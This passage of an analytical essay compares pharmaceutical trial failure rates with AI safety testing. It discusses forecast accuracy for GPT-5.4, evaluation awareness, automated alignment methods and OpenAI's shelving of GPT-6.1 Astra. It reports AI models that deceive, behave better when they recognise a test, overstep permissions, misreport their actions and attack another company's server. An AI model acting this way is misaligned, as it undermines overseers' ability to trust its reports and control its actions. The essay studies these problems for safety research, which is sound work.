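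The drug figures also leave out misuse, which is one of the main worries about AI. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by a physician who has worked in clinical trials, points out that drug developers look for harm to the people who take a drug, not for ways someone might use it against others.

### If the safety method is the drug

Most drugs that fail do so because they don't work, and far fewer fail because they do harm. People alarmed by the ninety percent figure often hear this, and it is a good reply if the AI model is compared to the drug. But researchers are also developing methods for making models safe, such as changes to training meant to reduce deception. If such a method is compared to the drug, the disease is the model's misbehaviour. The reply is then not reassuring, because a method that doesn't work leaves the model as dangerous as before.

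The drug figures don't provide an estimate of how often AI safety methods fail. Approval rates vary widely even between diseases, and there is no reason to expect AI safety to match the average. The more useful lesson comes from Phase II, where a drug can act as intended and still fail because its designers were wrong about the disease. Similarly, a training method could change what its designers wanted to change without affecting the cause of a model's deception.

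Failed methods may also be harder to recognise than failed drugs. Karnofsky notes that if researchers alter a model's training and then see fewer deceptive incidents, the model may have become less deceptive, better at deceiving, or better at judging when someone would catch it. A doctor would have the same trouble with a medicine that might lower the thermometer's reading without lowering the fever. An AI company might therefore go on relying on a method that had never worked, whereas a drug company can abandon a drug that it sees fail in Phase II.

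A method can also work on one model and fail on the next. The essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* imagines developers who get a fairly powerful AI to behave as intended, then use the same techniques on a far more powerful one. The techniques fail because of problems that a little tinkering would have fixed, but the new system leaves the developers no time for it.

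Developers can combine several methods in case one fails. Dung and Mai (2025) argue that every alignment technique may fail under some conditions, and that the success of combining techniques depends on how far their failures coincide. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions and fail independently, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. If half of each safeguard's misses instead come from a shared weakness that defeats all three at once, about 5% get through, which is fifty times as many. Developers therefore can't predict how often the methods will fail together from each method's failure rate alone.

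### If the test suite is the animal study

A developer's tests before release can also be compared to animal studies, and the model's behaviour in the world to the results in humans. The tests' value then depends on their predictive validity, the correlation that Scannell and Bosley call ρ. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) draws a similar lesson from older industries, where evaluation made products safer because it tracked real-world risks.

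Attrition is a poor measure of predictive validity because it also depends on how many candidates are good. If an AI company releases every model it trains, the models might be safe, or the company's tests might never detect problems.

Drug developers can't give patients the compounds that animal tests rejected to find out whether the tests were right, but AI researchers can deliberately build a faulty model and see whether their tests catch it. Karnofsky suggests training coding systems to write programs that look harmless to an inspector but do something unexpected when run. If a test suite flagged 40 of 50 deliberately faulty models and five of 50 normal ones, its sensitivity would be 80% and its specificity 90%. These figures might overstate how well the suite works, because planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones.

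How well a test suite predicts a model's behaviour also depends on the setting in which people use it. According to *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, drug companies need new evidence when they change a product or its intended patients, while AI companies often generalise their safety results too broadly. Tests that predict how a chatbot answers questions may predict little about what the same model does when it can run programs and send emails.

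### The odds calculation

Bayes' rule gives a precise way to work out how much the ninety percent figure should change anyone's mind. To compare two explanations of some evidence, one multiplies the prior odds between them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the evidence is under the first explanation divided by how probable it is under the second:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

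Company A, described earlier, has a weak predictor and a strict threshold, while Company B has a strong predictor and a lax threshold. Someone who thinks the drug industry is equally likely to resemble either one starts with odds of 1 to 1. If companies of each kind have a 30% chance of an attrition rate of about 90%, the likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.30, or 1, so seeing that rate leaves the odds at 1 to 1. Someone who started at 3 to 1 in favour of weak prediction would stay at 3 to 1.

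A high failure rate would be evidence of weak prediction if companies that predict poorly were more likely to produce it than companies that take more risks. If the chance of producing it were 30% for companies like A and 15% for companies like B, observing it would double the odds in favour of A. Supporting such a difference, for example by arguing that companies as reckless as B tend to go bankrupt, would require evidence about companies' finances and thresholds, which the failure rate doesn't provide.

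Results for marginal candidates would shift the odds much more. Company A's marginal candidates have an 8% chance of approval and Company B's have a 1.4% chance. The probability that 50 marginal candidates in a row would all fail is about 1.5% for a company like A and 49% for a company like B, so that result would shift the odds by a factor of 32 towards B, the better predictor. The failures would be evidence of skill because a company that accepts candidates this poor and still succeeds 10% of the time overall must be good at finding the better ones.

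It would also be useful to see what happens when a company becomes stricter. When the two companies tightened their thresholds to let through only 5% of bad candidates, B's success rate rose to 37% and A's to 11%. If a real company did the same and six of its next 20 drugs won approval, that result would be about 11 times as likely for a company like B as for one like A. Forecasts recorded before trials would help too, particularly if they covered rejected candidates.

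Even conclusive evidence about drug developers might barely change what we should believe about AI developers. For example, someone might think AI developers have a 70% chance of being poor predictors if drug developers are, and a 60% chance if drug developers aren't. If they think there is a 50% chance that drug developers are poor predictors, they should put the chance for AI developers at 65%. Learning for certain that drug developers predict poorly would raise it only to 70%. A bigger change would require a reason to think that the two kinds of prediction are closely related. Tests of AI systems would be more informative.

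### Who bears the cost of failure

When a drug fails in trials, most of the financial loss falls on the company that chose to test it and on that company's investors. OpenAI and a small company called Babylon estimate that failures in clinical development cost the industry about $45 billion a year, according to Fierce Biotech's *With fine-tuned AI models, OpenAI, Babylon aim to predict clinical trial successes*, which also mentions deep layoffs at small biotechnology firms. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* attributes about a third of the cost of each approved drug to failed candidates. Filipova and colleagues cite a much higher share, three quarters of research spending.

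Patients in the trial also bear some of the harm, as those who took Rothstein's ALS drug did. But they have agreed to the risk, there are relatively few of them, and doctors monitor them and can stop the treatment. In the physician's comparison, drugs have little or no history of harming people other than their users. Thalidomide is an exception, because the children it injured had not chosen to take it.

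A failed AI release can hurt many people who never agreed to anything. To see how this affects the threshold, let *p* be the chance that a model is safe, *V* the benefit of releasing a safe model and *L* the harm done by a dangerous one. Release is worthwhile on average if:

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

The break-even chance is *L* divided by (*V* + *L*). In the earlier example, a drug worth $1.2 billion was worth testing if it had at least a 5% chance of approval. If a safe AI model would also be worth $1.2 billion but a dangerous one would do $120 billion of harm, the model needs a 99% chance of being safe to be worth releasing. A company that had to pay for only $1.2 billion of that harm would break even at a 50% chance of safety, so it could profit on average from releases that were very harmful to everyone else.

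One response is to make companies pay for more of the harm. An analyst interviewed in Sky News Arabia's *"FDA" للذكاء الاصطناعي* prefers compulsory insurance and liability to an approval system. He thinks approval would be too slow and would crush small companies. Insurance would bring the company's threshold closer to society's as long as the insurer could pay, but no insurer could cover the disasters that worry people most.

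It is also much harder to show that a model clears a 99% threshold than that a drug clears a 5% one. The physician's comparison uses the statistical *rule of three*: if *n* independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 well-funded teams could get dangerous help from a model, about 3,000 teams would have to try and fail. At $1 million each, that would cost $3 billion, roughly 100 times as much as a typical Phase III trial, and the result would apply only to teams like those tested.

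A high threshold also does harm when it delays a useful model. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying an advanced model could do more damage than delaying a treatment for a disease, because the model might help with medical scans, drug discovery and much else. This is a strong objection if the model could do only limited and reversible harm. If *L* were $60 million in the example above, the break-even chance would be about 5%, the same as for the drug. The case for a much stricter threshold depends on the potential harm being very large or impossible to undo.

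Drug companies can also learn from a failure and try again. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes two widely discussed reasons why AI developers might not be able to. Capabilities might jump so suddenly that developers have to get the new system right on the first try, or a system might hide its faults so that nobody knows there is anything to fix.

Long shots are still reasonable in AI research if the tests are well contained. A company could train 100 models with experimental safety methods, expect 95 of the methods to fail, and learn a lot from the other five. But containment can fail before a model is released. Financial Express' *Same as pharma* describes how a group of OpenAI's agents broke into a server at Hugging Face, another AI company. A reader's comment on *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations* suggests that AI, like drug development, may need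 regulation of the research process as well as the finished product.

### Which inferences hold

| Inference from the drug figures | Does it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experts can test something for years and still miss important faults. | Yes | Most drugs that fail in people do so for biological reasons, after passing earlier tests. |
| Drug developers fail nine times in ten, so AI developers can't predict what their systems will do. | No | Skilled predictors who take long shots can fail as often, and skill may differ between fields. |
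| About 90% of advanced AI models will prove dangerous. | No | Safety failures are a minority of drug failures, and the rate leaves out approved drugs. |
| Most drugs fail for lack of efficacy, so the drug record gives no cause for concern about AI. | No | A safety method that lacks efficacy leaves a dangerous model dangerous. |
| If a test is informative, most of what passes it will turn out well. | No | When few candidates are good, most of those that pass even a good test can be bad. |
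| Nobody should release an AI system without fully understanding how it works. | No | Trials can show that a drug works before anyone knows why, though an AI system may change after its tests. |
| Developers' confidence in their own safety methods needs independent checking. | Yes, but the evidence is indirect | Investigators expected 60% of their trials to succeed and 43% did. AI developers may be more or less overconfident. |
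| Drug companies sensibly bet on long shots, so AI companies can too. | Only in well-contained research | A drug's sponsor and consenting volunteers bear most of the cost of failure. After an AI release, bystanders may bear it. |

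## How well tests before release have predicted AI behaviour

AI developers can check their predictions directly by forecasting how often a model will misbehave, then counting how often it does after release. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4, which it added to ChatGPT in March 2026.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would behave in unwanted ways. They took people's conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind became the forecast. The same model later checked about 700,000 real conversations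 with GPT-5.4. The researchers finalised the forecasts after the release but before looking at these results.

The table gives seven of the 20 comparisons, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Supporting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
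| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating things its own reasoning had marked as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misreporting the results of its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |

The forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 behaviours, too high for seven and right for one. All nine forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 were too low, and so too optimistic. The largest error was for the calculator trick, which was 21 times as common as forecast. Forecasts of banned content, such as hate speech, were too low in two-thirds of comparisons, both for GPT-5.4 (six of nine) and for two earlier models (12 of 18).

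Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between their simulation and the real product. Even when they had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations in the simulator, the rates didn't match those in real use. They estimate that without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was in the software that generated the replies, and say they have since fixed it. The fix is encouraging, but they found the fault by comparing the forecasts with real use, and the next simulator may have a different one.

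Across three models and 60 comparisons, the forecasts correlated with the observed rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, and anyone who knew roughly which ones were rare would get a high correlation.

A harder test is to compare the simulation with a forecast that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better on average. It was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine whose rates changed less. Before release, a developer doesn't know which group a behaviour will fall into.

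The simulation was better at predicting the direction of change than its size. When a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. For banned content, it was right in 12 of 13 such cases, while OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in seven. A developer could therefore use the simulation to learn that a problem was probably getting worse, but could not rely on it to estimate by how much.

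These results cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations without attached files. They exclude business customers and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which can edit files and send requests to other computers. To simulate an agent safely, researchers have to invent plausible responses from those computers. Williams and colleagues' simulations were realistic enough that when another model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the wrong one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing. But a realistic simulation can still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, as the ChatGPT forecasts did.

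### Behaviour too rare to appear in tests

If a model does something disastrous once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including a case. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI developer, tried to forecast such behaviour from small samples. A model that refuses a dangerous request almost every time may still occasionally comply, so they estimated the chance of a harmful answer to each request, then looked at how the highest chance grew as they tried more requests.

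Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests gets a harmful answer once in a million attempts (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Jones and colleagues' method assumes that it will shrink by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in requests, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would then get a harmful answer about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could forecast this risk before seeing any harmful answers.

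In one test, the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000. For requests about making dangerous chemical and biological substances, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some errors must have been very large. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low. Overestimates of risk are safer than underestimates like those in the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

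The two results are hard to compare because Jones and colleagues never used data from a real release. They generated the test requests and the "deployment" requests in the same way, which removes the mismatch that caused most of OpenAI's large errors. They also point out that real attackers may change their requests in response to the model.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave better as a result. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness by showing GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asking whether each came from a test or from real use. The model classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a telltale name often revealed that a record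 came from a test.

A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily consider unprompted whether it is being tested, or act on that recognition. In tests of alignment (whether a model does what people intend), GPT-5.2 reasoned unprompted that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of cases in real conversations.

If models behave differently when they recognise a test, forecasts could be far off. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and misbehaves in only 0.1% of those, but misbehaves in 2% of real tasks and of tests it doesn't recognise. The developer will measure a rate of about 0.12%, some 17 times lower than the real one. Running ten times as many tests would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error. A model that was good at spotting tests could also look safer than one that misbehaved less in real tasks.

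*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes between models that suspect a test because of the task and those that suspect one because of the surroundings. A task that makes a model suspicious in a test will probably do the same in real use, so the test is still a fair guide. But a model that notices something artificial about the test computer may behave differently on a real one. Replaying real conversations helps with this second problem. On three measures of evaluation awareness, GPT-5.2's rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real ones.

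### How often safety methods work

Developers also have to predict whether a method for making a model safer will work. If these methods are the counterpart of drugs, their success rate is the closest thing in AI to a drug's likelihood of approval.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested many methods on ten kinds of failure, including deception and *sycophancy* (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). AI agents proposed ways to retrain small models, tried each for about 30 minutes, and used the scores to choose what to try next. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures.

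Only four of the seven failures had a human idea that scored above zero without noticeably damaging the model's general abilities. At least four of the 30 ideas therefore worked and at least three didn't, which puts the success rate per idea between 13% and 90%. Even a success rate of 13% would not mean that the other ideas were useless, because the scoring multiplied together the improvements on each failure's three to five tests. A method that helped greatly on two tests and not at all on a third scored zero. The researchers also had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing the results.

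The agents had that chance, and they found a working method for each of the ten failures. Each reported method was the best of roughly 150, and the top score in a group that large is usually partly luck. But the leading method for every failure also improved the model's score on a separate test that the agents had never seen, which is better evidence. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and usually in longer conversations in which another AI tried to provoke the failure.

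In two larger experiments, agents worked on ten failures at once. Of the 340 retrained versions of one model, 34% improved on all ten, as did 62% of the 227 versions of another. These rates are far above the success rate of new drugs, but each attempt built on earlier ones, and some of the improved models had only learned to refuse harmless requests more often.

Chen and colleagues also showed that a method can easily pass a test without solving the problem. They had agents try to improve a model's score on a single test of *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. The agents' best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that test, but on two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model 12% worse on the other. The same thing happened with *jailbreaks*, which are requests worded to get round a model's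 refusals. Three teams of agents each made good progress on a different test, but their winning methods did no better on average than the original model on the tests they hadn't seen.

Even a broader set of tests seemed better at rejecting bad methods than at choosing among good ones. For deception, methods near the middle of the rankings did about as well as the winner in the longer conversations. Under Scannell and Bosley's model, we would expect something like this if the tests had low predictive validity. However, Chen and colleagues checked only four methods for each of two failures, and they suggest that the small models may have had little room left to improve.

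The gains therefore held outside the tests that the agents were trying to pass, but nobody has shown that they hold in real use. Chen and colleagues say that their tests are only proxies for behaviour after release, and that they did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training. The ten chosen methods may also have side effects. All of them lowered the model's score for following detailed instructions, five by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The methods still passed the check on general abilities because its samples were too small to establish a drop of that size.

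### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

A company's decision not to release a model it has built is the nearest AI counterpart to dropping a drug in trials. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

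This may be a success for testing, but the decision depended on how much misbehaviour OpenAI was willing to accept as well as how much it expected. If tests suggest that a model will exceed its instructions in one task in 200, a company that tolerates one in 100 will release it and a company that tolerates one in 1,000 won't, though both have made the same forecast.

OpenAI's explanation was partly about where to set that limit. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that with safety and alignment "there's a trade-off" and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain added that the bar is particularly high for models released to users. The new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but Mint describes a choice between making it more persistent and making sure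 it stayed within its authority. A company that cared more about persistence might have released it.

OpenAI's limit may also have changed. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from releasing models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due the same week. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called for slower AI development. Under that pressure, a company might shelve a model it would have released a year earlier, even if its tests had not improved.

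It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra should count as a failed candidate, because OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. Astra failed if every version counts as a candidate, but if the candidate is the underlying model, it is still in development. Drug statistics have a similar problem when one drug is tested for several diseases.

A cancelled release also leaves the forecast unchecked, because nobody will see how the model would have behaved with the public. In July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's agents did something the company had failed to foresee when they attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

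### Records that would measure foresight

Researchers can't calculate a success rate from one problem that tests caught and another they missed. They would need forecasts registered before release, records of every candidate model, and counts of the predicted behaviours after release.

The developer should give its forecasts as numbers and record with them the highest rate of each behaviour it would accept. Otherwise outsiders can't tell a bad forecast from a high tolerance for risk. The forecasts should also be dated and public, because otherwise readers may see only the final version of a study. Williams and colleagues, for example, registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before GPT-5.4's release. These did not do significantly better than either the lazy forecast or one based on OpenAI's existing tests. The researchers then improved the simulator, registered new forecasts on 20 April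 and began looking at the results the next day. The new forecasts beat those based on the existing tests. The researchers later found errors in the figures they had used for comparison, and correcting them made the simulation look less good.

Shelved models matter for the same reason as untested drugs. Suppose a developer builds 20 models, releases 12 and shelves eight, and two of the 12 turn out to be unsafe. The public sees only the 12 releases, which don't show how well the tests worked. If all eight shelved models were unsafe, the tests caught eight of ten unsafe models and passed all ten safe ones. If only two of the eight were unsafe, the tests caught two of four unsafe models and blocked six of 16 safe ones.

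*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) discusses this problem for companies that use tests to approve changes to AI products, such as a customer-support agent. When a company approves or rejects a change on tests alone, it doesn't measure the change's effect on users, so it may not notice if the tests stop working. The paper proposes picking some of these changes at random and trying them on real users anyway. A company can do this with a support agent at little risk, but no responsible company would release a model that had failed its safety tests to find out whether the tests were right. It could run a random selection of rejected models on replayed conversations, or let a few staff use them under close supervision, but these are still tests, so they would provide weaker evidence than a release.

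Companies' usual statistics after release don't count the behaviours in the forecast, so they can't show whether it was right. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that clicks, speed and completed tasks measure whether a product meets its owner's goals, and argues that companies don't use such data to check claims about alignment. Williams and colleagues' study, published two months later, is an exception, but it used the same AI checker before and after release. If the checker misses half the deceptive replies both times, the forecast can look accurate while the true rate is twice the predicted one. People would need to check a sample of the replies by hand to find this error.

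OpenAI had five of its models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and compared the results with its estimates of the models' behaviour in real use. In Williams and colleagues' version of this test, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's private data. An independent group could make rough forecasts this way for any model it could use, but it would need the developer's records of real conversations to check them.
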